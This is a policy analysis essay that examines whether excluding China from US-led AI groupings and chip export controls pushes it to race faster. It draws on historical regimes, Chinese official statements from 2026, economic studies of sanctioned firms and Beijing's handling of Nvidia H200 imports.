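Chinese commentators often use China's space programme to argue that exclusion backfires. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote in a comment on the US-led AI alliance that exclusion from the International Space Station "spurred China's independent development of the Tiangong space station".

China's plan for a space station predates both the present ISS agreement and the American ban on cooperation with China. China approved its crewed space programme in September 1992, with a station as the third and last stage. The ISS partners signed their present agreement in 1998. The Wolf Amendment, a provision in American budget law that bars NASA from bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress permits it, dates from 2011. China's exclusion arguably began in the 1980s, when the United States, Europe, Canada and Japan were already planning a station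 together. But China did not put anyone into orbit until 2003, so membership was probably not a realistic alternative in 1992.

The timetable gives little sign that exclusion sped up China's existing plan for a space station. In 2010, the year before the Wolf Amendment ban, China announced that it would complete a station around 2020. It launched the core module in April 2021 and finished assembling the station in late 2022, about two years behind schedule.

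Exclusion may have changed how much China built alone. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister of science said publicly that China hoped to become the 17th partner in the ISS. If the other partners had agreed, China might have contributed a module and postponed its own station, much as Russia put its plans for a successor to Mir into the joint project. Exclusion is thus a plausible reason why there are now two stations in orbit, but a poor explanation of why China wanted a station or how quickly it built one. The AI equivalent would be a separate Chinese set of chips, software and standards, which could develop without speeding up frontier research.

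### Why China joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China sent observers to a preparatory meeting in Rome in 1986 but declined to sign the treaty. It joined less than four years after the treaty was agreed, partly because of trade pressure.

Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, used interviews with officials to reconstruct the debate in Beijing over joining the Montreal Protocol. The State Planning Commission feared that the treaty would hold back economic growth, and the Ministry of Chemical Industry wanted to protect newly built factories. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join. Article 4 of the protocol prohibits members from trading with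 non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them, so Chinese refrigerator makers would have lost their markets in member countries if China had stayed out. The rule also threatened China's supply of CFCs, because it imported 40 percent of those it used in 1991.

Despite the threat, China's ministries agreed not to sign until the treaty guaranteed money and technology for developing countries. China had a strong bargaining position because it was the developing world's largest producer and consumer of these chemicals and could easily have made far more. It proposed an international fund in 1989 and lobbied for it with India. In June 1990 the members created one through the London Amendment. Its preamble, reproduced in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), acknowledges that developing countries need "special provision". China ratified a year later.

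Zhao and Ortolano consider the fund the main incentive. The trade rule helped by giving a powerful ministry a reason to argue for joining, and its pressure on China would end once China joined. The fund then paid much of the cost for industries that stood to lose. A rule that punished China for making CFCs and offered no way to escape the punishment would have given refrigerator makers and chemical plants a common interest in resisting.

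Signing did not reduce production right away. In 1996 China exceeded its voluntary target for producing the chemicals by 94 percent and its target for using them by 65 percent. Some ministries overstated how much their industries used, because higher figures could bring in more aid. From 1997 the government had local environmental bureaus inspect factories and check the numbers, and by 1999 China had met its first binding limits. An AI agreement that paid countries for restraint would similarly tempt them to exaggerate what they were giving up.

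China was slower to accept limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide its farmers used widely. The members added it to the protocol in 1992, but China had still not ratified the addition more than a decade after joining the protocol. Its agriculture ministry and its tobacco monopoly objected because nobody had shown that the substitutes would work in Chinese conditions. China could not get further aid for demonstration projects until it ratified, but it wanted the aid to help it decide whether to ratify. The treaty and the fund were the same as for CFCs, but compliance with the methyl bromide limits looked more costly.

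### How far the four cases reach

| Regime | Could China join? | What joining offered | Military stakes | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Very little, at the cost of testing its bomb above ground | Very high | Refused and kept building |
| MTCR, 1987 | It applied in 2004 and did not get in | A vote on the rules and better standing | High | Made promises and partly kept them |
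| ISS, 1998 | No | Shared costs and technology | Moderate | Carried out its earlier plan |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Trade, money and technology | None | Held out, then joined |

Openness does not explain the pattern, since China refused one open regime and joined the other. Military stakes seem to explain it better, but the regime with no military stakes also offered the most money, so the four cases cannot separate their effects. The three conditions (openness, large benefits and high military stakes) can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them.

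The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the controls on methyl bromide offer limited evidence about what decides whether China joins a regime. China joined the treaty, despite the very high military stakes, because it could keep its weapons. It stayed out of the methyl bromide controls because compliance looked expensive, even though there were no military stakes. Both cases suggest that Beijing looks mainly at what it would give up under a regime and what it would get in return, and that military stakes matter because they usually mean giving up a great deal.

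None of the four cases shows a clear acceleration caused by China's absence, so critics have no good example of the effect they fear. But four cases are far too few to rule it out. If exclusion made China speed up in half of all cases, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no acceleration in four independent cases (0.5⁴). Only the missile club and the space station excluded China when it wanted to join, and with two cases the chance rises to 25 percent.

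Frontier AI also combines the military stakes of the bomb with the commercial uses of the refrigerator, which were separate in these cases. Just as the ministry that wanted to export refrigerators could accept another coolant, a Chinese company that wants to sell AI services might accept limits on the most dangerous models in exchange for advanced chips. The Chinese military would probably see those limits more the way Mao saw the test ban. Offering China a way to join, as O'Keefe's open club would, is therefore more likely to work if the terms benefit the commercial side of the Chinese government without asking the military side to accept permanent inferiority.

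Time may be the bigger problem. Even with a fund, the threat of trade restrictions and no military objections, China took nearly four years to join the Montreal Protocol, several times as long as the current American lead in AI.

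## How Beijing has answered US-led AI groupings

Between June and November 2026, Chinese officials responded to several American AI plans that excluded China. Their responses bear on the first two claims in the critics' argument, that Beijing sees such groupings as containment and that this view strengthens the people in China who argue for speed.

None of these groupings slows its own members' AI development. At the June summit of Pax Silica, Jacob Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation*. Beijing's answers are therefore evidence of how it reacts to being left out, but only weak evidence of how it would react to a bloc that also limited its own members.

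### Competing for members

G7 leaders discussed their "trusted partners" scheme in June at a summit to which China was not invited. Meanwhile, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI organisation that any country could join, Quartz reported. Zhao Haibing, a senior economic official, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to developing technology.

China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, so being left out of US-led groupings can't be why Beijing wanted one of its own. American chip controls, which are older, could be part of the reason. The timing still made WAICO look like a reply to the G7, and the US-led groupings gave China something to contrast with its own offer.

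China made that offer mainly to developing countries. On 16 July, the day WAICO's founders signed their agreement, Chinese state television asked about claims that China was courting the Global South to gain the upper hand in AI. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and offered 30 countries an AI-powered weather warning system, according to the ministry's transcript for 17 July 2026.

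Washington was competing for some of the same countries. The draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, which cast doubt on Kazakhstan's dual membership, was addressed to all 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. It included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", a passage quoted in the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026). The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter, or whether officials would change it first.

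Barring a club's members from joining China's organisation goes further than leaving China out, and Beijing attacked this restriction. On 19 August, Lin said that every country had the right to choose its own partners. He added that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI" (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*).

Lin did not ask for China to be admitted to Pax Silica, though China had wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime and the International Space Station. In AI, Beijing seems to care less about joining the US-led group than about losing members of its own.

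Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, was blunter than the ministry. He told Qi and Yin that Washington wanted to cut China off from critical resources and hardware and to gain an edge "via geopolitical containment". His interpretation depends heavily on hardware, so it's unclear what he would have thought of a grouping that didn't involve chips.

### What the September replies objected to

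Amodei's essay of 12 September combined a slowdown, coordination among democracies and chip controls against China. A hostile reply from Beijing could be aimed at any of the three, so it would be weak evidence of which one Beijing objects to most.

Beijing's first official reply mentioned neither chips nor slowing down. On 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter asked the Foreign Ministry in a single question about the American calls to slow down and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, according to the ministry's transcript.

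In English, Guo seems to be dismissing fears about AI itself. The Chinese phrase, 散播各种威胁叙事, means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which could refer at least as easily to the claim that China is a threat. Two Chinese-language reports differed on what Guo had rejected. A state television report, relayed by the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026), described the question as one about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat and did not mention the slowdown. The Hong Kong service etnet (2026) presented the same reply as a response to the calls to slow down.

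Bloomberg then asked Guo to clarify. Its question covered the slowdown and the dangers of AI, including biological weapons, but not the supposed threat from China. Guo replied on 15 September that AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to the ministry's transcript. He also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that he also said no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

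Guo neither endorsed nor rejected slowing down. The two questions differed mainly in whether they mentioned a Chinese threat, so the milder second answer suggests that the mention had annoyed the ministry. But the ministry had also had a day to think, and may have wanted to correct the impression that it did not take the risks seriously.

State media were much harsher. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of "containment provisions", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers, whose comments appear in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow it down by restricting its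 access to chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Xiang objected to a slowdown in which one side also controls the other's chips, and Xiao objected to the motives of the company proposing it. Neither objection is to slowing AI as such. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, made much the same point as Xiang from outside China. In The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, she asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's computing power.

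It is also unclear how much of the anger was about the essay. Stan writes that China's Commerce Ministry called it further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". The Associated Press report in The Korea Times connects the ministry's complaints about an American AI monopoly to an advisory in which the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The two reports may describe different remarks, but Beijing had evidently been arguing with Washington about AI before Amodei published his essay that weekend.

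An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also suggests the resentment was older. It appeared on the same day as Amodei's, so it was probably not a reply. Chen wrote that some countries invoked national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet summarising a Washington Post report. He also called AI a new arena of great-power rivalry.

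This partly supports the first link in the critics' argument. A senior official saw American technology policy as an attempt to hold other countries back, and he reached that view independently of Amodei's proposal. If most of the leadership already agrees with him, a new bloc would mostly confirm an existing suspicion, so forming it would do less additional harm.

### A declaration and a chip rule in the same week

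In November the Trump administration gave Beijing two separate measures to answer almost at once, an AI grouping and a chip control. The grouping came first, on 15 November, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration.

The State Department's text, which Tulsa Today reprinted, does not mention China in its opening clauses, but it calls for coordinated efforts to address "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", both familiar American complaints about China. The signatories also agreed to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, according to The Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing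 the Financial Times, reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

When Pax Silica began, the State Department said that it did not mean to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Beijing evidently thinks otherwise. On 16 November 2026, when Bloomberg asked whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed drawing ideological lines or "forming exclusive groupings", according to the ministry's transcript. The Chinese version, which Hangzhou.com.cn (2026) carried, is a little more scornful, with the phrase 封闭排他的小圈子, or "closed and exclusive little circles".

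On the same day, the Trump administration announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Mao had made no threats in her answer about the declaration.

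Chen Xu, another Chinese official, was milder when asked about the new chip rule at a briefing for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He said that AI should not become the exclusive property of one group or country. UDN's *美國擴大AI晶片管制 陸方：人工智慧不應成為某國專利* (2026) quotes him calling for countries to study such issues together. However, Chen chaired APEC's senior officials and had good reason to be polite as a host.

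The contrast suggests that Beijing minds losing chips more than being outside a grouping. This makes sense, because the declaration took nothing from China immediately, whereas the new rule would close off computing power that Chinese companies could still rent. Two reactions in one week are thin evidence, and a grouping with stronger powers might have drawn a stronger reply. But if the pattern holds, a bloc that adopted limits without chip controls would provoke China less than one with both, though supporters count on those controls to keep the lead.

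### The talks that went on

Beijing and Washington kept talking about AI throughout these disputes. Trump and Xi held a summit in Washington in September, less than two weeks after the replies to Amodei. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

With such a channel, each government could warn the other about a serious accident before a misunderstanding turned into a security crisis. VOA reported in mid-November that the agreed notification mechanism was not yet working and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted to use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how the warnings would operate and to share ways of testing advanced AI systems.

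Trump and Xi met on 19 November, four days after the San Francisco Declaration. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, 2026). In Xinhua's more general account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, which the Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention, according to The Straits Times.

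Neither exclusion nor new chip controls therefore stopped China from discussing AI safety in these months. This is evidence against the more pessimistic critics, who might have expected a hostile grouping to end such talks. It is weaker evidence about the race. Both sides can gain from a warning system and from keeping humans in charge of weapons without slowing down, so a government could sign both agreements and keep racing. Xi also had his own reasons to keep the Shenzhen meeting friendly, since he was hosting a major summit and wanted to show that he could manage relations with Washington.

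Trump was not offering to slow down together with China, so nobody knows how Beijing would answer such an offer. He said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, well above Anthropic's estimate of several months.

### How much official words can prove

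A statement is good evidence of a belief only if the speaker would be much less likely to make it without that belief. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese officials would denounce an exclusive grouping 95 percent of the time if they feared containment, and 80 percent of the time if they only wanted to look generous to other countries. Someone who was 50 percent sure that Beijing feared containment should become about 54 percent sure after hearing the denunciation, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54. If Beijing instead made a sacrifice that was four times as likely if it feared containment than if it did not, the same person should become 80 percent sure.

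The second of those invented figures is as high as 80 percent because China wants other countries to join WAICO and use its models, so it would gain from calling American groupings selfish whatever it privately thought of them. India is one of the countries it has courted. Xi went to New Delhi in September for the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and proposed that its members cooperate on open-source AI. According to the ministry's transcript of 14 September, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, assured him that no third party would affect India's relations with China. Two months later India signed the San Francisco Declaration. Mao's complaint about exclusive groupings, made the next day, was meant for governments like Modi's as well as for Washington.

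Lin had already opposed drawing ideological lines in July, before the declaration existed, and Mao used nearly the same words about the declaration in November. Her answer therefore shows that China has a settled position on American technology groupings, but not that this declaration changed anyone's mind.

Chen Yixin's essay is somewhat better evidence because he published it in a journal belonging to China's internet regulator, whose readers are presumably mostly Chinese, so he had less reason to try to win over Indonesia or Brazil. But he also posted it on social media, and a minister of state security has an interest in describing the world as dangerous because danger makes his ministry more important. The threat of countermeasures over chips is stronger evidence than either kind of complaint, and it would be stronger still if Beijing carried it out despite some harm to itself.

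Global Times had freely used the word "containment", but neither Guo, in his reply of 14 September, nor Mao, in hers of 16 November, used it. The ministry may have left the accusation to the press to keep room for the talks with Trump, or the newspaper may simply exaggerate. Either way, quoting Global Times as though it were Xi would overstate how firmly Beijing has committed itself to that accusation.

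The same doubts apply to Beijing's reassuring statements. Promises to keep AI under human control are easy to make and appeal to third countries. A supporter shouldn't rely on Guo's assurance that China takes the risks of AI seriously any more than a critic should rely on Mao's complaint.

The first link is therefore better supported for chip controls than for groupings. Complaints about the chip controls come from several parts of the Chinese state, include a threat, and concern a policy openly meant to slow China's progress. Beijing would make most of its statements about the groupings themselves anyway.

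### Whether pressure helps the advocates of speed

The second link is harder to test because it concerns arguments among Chinese officials, most of which happen in private. Global Times' *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), a commentary on the draft letter, comes closest to stating the link publicly. It predicts that Washington's "containment posture" will speed the growth of a parallel technology system, because the resulting insecurity will be the strongest incentive to build alternatives. Besides the space station, its main example is the growth of China's own graphics chips under escalating American bans.

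A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious reason to tell foreigners that pressure on China backfires, whether or not it does, because American readers who believe it may ease the pressure. Mao made a related claim on 12 November 2026, when the BBC asked how China would react to further limits on technology exports. According to the ministry's transcript, she replied that China's scientific progress relies on "independent innovation and open cooperation". A government that wanted to discourage further controls would naturally describe them as useless.

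Even taken at its word, the commentary predicts only that China will put more money into computing power, open-source software and technical standards, which is not quite what the critics fear. More computing power could speed up frontier AI, but the commentary does not call for dropping safety work, and it says that people everywhere must work together to keep autonomous weapons from going out of control. If China built its own chips, it might become more independent of the United States without becoming less careful.

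Chen Yixin's essay suggests that foreign pressure can strengthen caution about what other countries could do with AI. Along with his complaint about restrictions, he called for China to move faster in setting up a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News. He warned that powerful models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could find software flaws on a large scale and put China's critical infrastructure at risk. He also feared that "hostile forces" would use AI against the country's political and ideological security.

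Someone who shares these fears might want stricter rules for AI inside China but also stronger Chinese AI to defend against foreign attacks, so this kind of caution is compatible with racing. Someone who mainly worries that humans will lose control of AI has a reason to slow down even if no enemy ever interferes with it. Guo's second reply in September came closer to that worry, though he did not indicate that it should limit how fast Chinese companies develop AI. Chen's call for more safety is not enough to count his essay as support for pacing.

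Chinese foreign policy scholars have been more interested in keeping relations with Washington stable. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, said strategic competition would be hard to change, so the two countries had to keep domestic politics from taking the relationship hostage. According to CBS News, Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, welcomed the September agreements on crisis management for a similar reason.

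All three experts take the rivalry as given and want cooperation to survive it. This suggests that Chinese experts can still argue for cooperation under containment, but it doesn't settle whether containment makes caution harder to defend. They were talking about diplomacy, and a scholar can favour more meetings with Americans while wanting Chinese laboratories to develop AI as fast as possible. People who comment for foreign newspapers may also be more sympathetic to cooperation than the officials who allocate chips to laboratories.

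The most direct evidence for the second link would be an account from someone who argued for limits inside the Chinese system and lost because of American pressure. The former diplomat Fu Ying, the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan and the AI researcher Zeng Yi know the Chinese debate about AI risk well enough to judge such an account, or perhaps to give one. Whoever gave it would have to say which proposal failed and who opposed it, because a Chinese adviser who simply wanted Americans to sell China more chips would also make the general claim that containment weakens moderates.

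## Whether outside pressure has made China move faster

No frontier AI regime is in operation, so the closest real test of the third link in the critics' argument, that China would move faster or take less care, is the American effort to keep China from getting advanced chips. The United States began that effort in October 2022 and tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024.

Chip controls probably provoke Beijing more than exclusion from a safety regime would, but they also do more to hold China back. The country imposing them keeps developing AI at full speed, whereas the members of a pacing bloc would be slowing down. If the controls sped up Chinese AI despite the loss of chips, that would be strong evidence for critics who say exclusion would intensify the race. If they did not, either the provocation had little effect or the loss of chips cancelled it out.

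Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Anthropic points out that American export law has covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The controls have therefore provoked Beijing since 2022 as much as fully effective ones would have, but have caused its companies only part of the intended shortage.

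### Before and after October 2022

China's plans for AI are older than the controls. The national AI plan of July 2017 called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025, as steps toward its 2030 goal. The plan therefore already called for rapid progress between 2022 and 2026. Critics who say the controls sped China up would have to show that it moved faster than planned, which is difficult because the plan set targets for the size of the AI industry but not for the capabilities of its models.

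The figures for the state chip fund are firmer. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. This is consistent with a modest acceleration after the controls, but three rounds are very little evidence of a trend. Washington also restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, so even the earlier increase does not show what China would have spent without American pressure.

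Company spending rose too, but the worldwide AI boom is a strong alternative explanation to the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls began, and technology companies everywhere started buying chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was still more than doubling each year in late 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, but its American competitors, which faced no controls, were doing much the same.

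Chinese chip production looks less impressive. In the forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output of computing power halves relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. Huawei's output could still grow. If Nvidia's tripled, for example, Huawei's would rise by 50 percent. China would then be more self-sufficient but further behind in computing power. Anthropic attributes the relative decline to gaps in China's supply chain. Chinese companies cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

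The clearest change after 2022 is in software. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that the number of Chinese open models, which anyone can download, rose rapidly after that year. Around major American policy events, weekly forks (copies that developers make of a software project to modify it) rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese language-model projects and 0.012 for American ones, a difference of about one fork per project every eight weeks. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

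Jin and colleagues present this as an association, without claiming that the controls caused it. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones removes some of the effect of ChatGPT, which excited developers in both countries, but not all of it. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to turn to models they could download. Beijing had also been encouraging open-source software since well before 2022.

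Export controls could most plausibly speed up frontier AI by pushing Chinese laboratories to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the first controls. But Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and therefore many chips. American laboratories can also read what Chinese ones publish and use the same methods on more hardware. Efficiency has probably helped Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to pull ahead.

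### What happened to companies under American controls

Economists have studied individual companies more closely than the country as a whole. The most detailed study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), finds that companies respond to controls by doing more research. It examines a 2007 American rule on civilian goods with military uses. The US government had planned to cover 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a public consultation, which let the researchers compare Chinese companies that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with those that had imported only products in the 18 dropped ones.

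A study tracked 10,382 companies between 2000 and 2013. Among those that lost access to restricted American goods, imports of these goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and the companies could not fully replace them from other countries. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent, so the extra research did not fully make up for the lost access.

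When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in patents was. They also found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 percent more patents related to those goods, but this was a rise from only about 2 patents a year per hundred suppliers to about 9.

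In *Technological Decoupling?*, World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found instead that Chinese companies applied for fewer patents when the US government put them on its Entity List. Foreign organisations on the list need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Among about 28,000 Chinese companies that regularly filed patents, the economists identified 182 on the list and compared them with companies that were not on it but had similar patent histories. Being on the list reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for quality.

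Companies that had worked with American inventors before being listed accounted for the whole decline. Those with the largest stocks of patents lost less. The controls seem to have hurt companies mainly by cutting them off from American knowledge. This is consistent with *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), which found that American patent filings in China fell 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields of technology relative to other fields.

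Other studies of the Entity List disagree even about research spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that listed companies did not spend more. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. Intensity usually means spending as a share of sales, so a 14 percent fall in sales would produce the same rise without any extra spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that research spending and patent applications both increased.

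| Study | American measure | Companies | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods with military uses | 10,382 importers, 2000–2013 | Research spending +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | 182 listed, among about 28,000 | Patents −9.9%, or −14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Matched companies, 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending |
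| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity List | Publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity +16.58% the next year |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List | Companies traded in mainland China, 2017–2022 | More patents and research spending |

The differences may come partly from the type of measure. A company that loses one imported component has a clear problem and can hire engineers to solve it. A company on the Entity List may lose suppliers, customers and research partners at once. Today's controls on AI chips, like the 2007 rule, target a product, but advanced chips are harder to replace than machine parts.

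These company studies offer little evidence about the October 2022 controls because their data mostly end by that year. They also measure patents and budgets, but a laboratory can greatly improve its AI models without patenting anything. Because the studies compare Chinese companies with one another, they would miss a change that affected every company. If American pressure led Beijing to support every technology company in China, companies on and off the list would both do more research, and the comparison would show no effect.

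So the critics can fairly claim that controls sometimes make Chinese companies try harder, but not yet that the extra effort outweighs what the companies lose.

### What Beijing did when Washington loosened the controls

If China was making its own chips because of American controls, loosening those controls should have weakened its drive to do so. A partial test came in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent fee. The H200 was about six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, though it was not Nvidia's best chip. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the offer. One proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200.

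In January 2026 the US government published a new licensing rule that limited Nvidia's chip shipments to China to half the number it shipped to American customers and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. That same month, according to Lilly in *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*, Beijing told customs officers not to let H200s in and technology companies to buy them only when necessary.

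Beijing later relaxed this a little, and by August it was approving some deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's US allowance of up to 100,000 chips still had to stay outside mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to cross the border. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

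Chinese companies wanted the chips. CNA reported that an unofficial server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allowed, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency did not ease when Washington loosened the chip controls, and it probably slowed Chinese frontier AI. A government that cared only about reaching the frontier quickly would have let the chips in. Keeping them out is good evidence of Beijing's priorities because, unlike complaining at a press conference, it required a sacrifice. It also shows that independence from American technology is a separate aim from speed at the frontier, and that Beijing will give up some speed for it.

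It is less certain how much speed Beijing gave up. Officials reportedly told companies that they could use limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. That would protect training, which matters most for frontier AI, while giving Chinese chipmakers customers. Companies could also use American chips abroad, so keeping the chips out of mainland China slowed AI development less than the stockpile in Hong Kong suggests. Beijing may also have been holding out for better terms.

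The test also cannot show that the earlier controls had no effect. After three years of restrictions, Chinese officials had good reason to expect Washington to reverse its policy again. A company that rebuilt its software around the H200 could lose its supply in the next dispute. The controls may have strengthened China's desire for its own chips in a way a temporary concession could not reverse. If the same is true of exclusion, inviting China into a bloc a few years later would not undo the damage.

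A rule on overseas data centres that Washington issued on 16 November 2026 soon justified the caution. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips at roughly 15,800 points each. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission if it starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies.

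The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved buyers, and says the rule dropped an unenforced control on exporting AI model weights. The day after Washington issued the rule, Nvidia said without explanation that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

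*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in places like Malaysia. But the rule is not a ban, since officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), which also says that companies have 90 days to work out whether existing operations need permission. Politics may also affect enforcement. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

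The rule means that keeping the H200s out would hurt Chinese companies more, because they can no longer count on renting chips abroad. If Beijing now lets in the chips in Hong Kong, it was probably relying on foreign data centres when it kept them out. If it still refuses them, it must want independence badly enough to accept a real slowdown at the frontier.

### How far behind China is

A good measure of China's lag over time would show whether the controls had slowed China relative to the United States, but the published estimates measure different things. Anthropic's estimate of several months compares the most capable models in each country. Trump claimed a year or more without saying what he was comparing. Scher and colleagues' six months is the time China would need to catch up if the United States stopped advancing.

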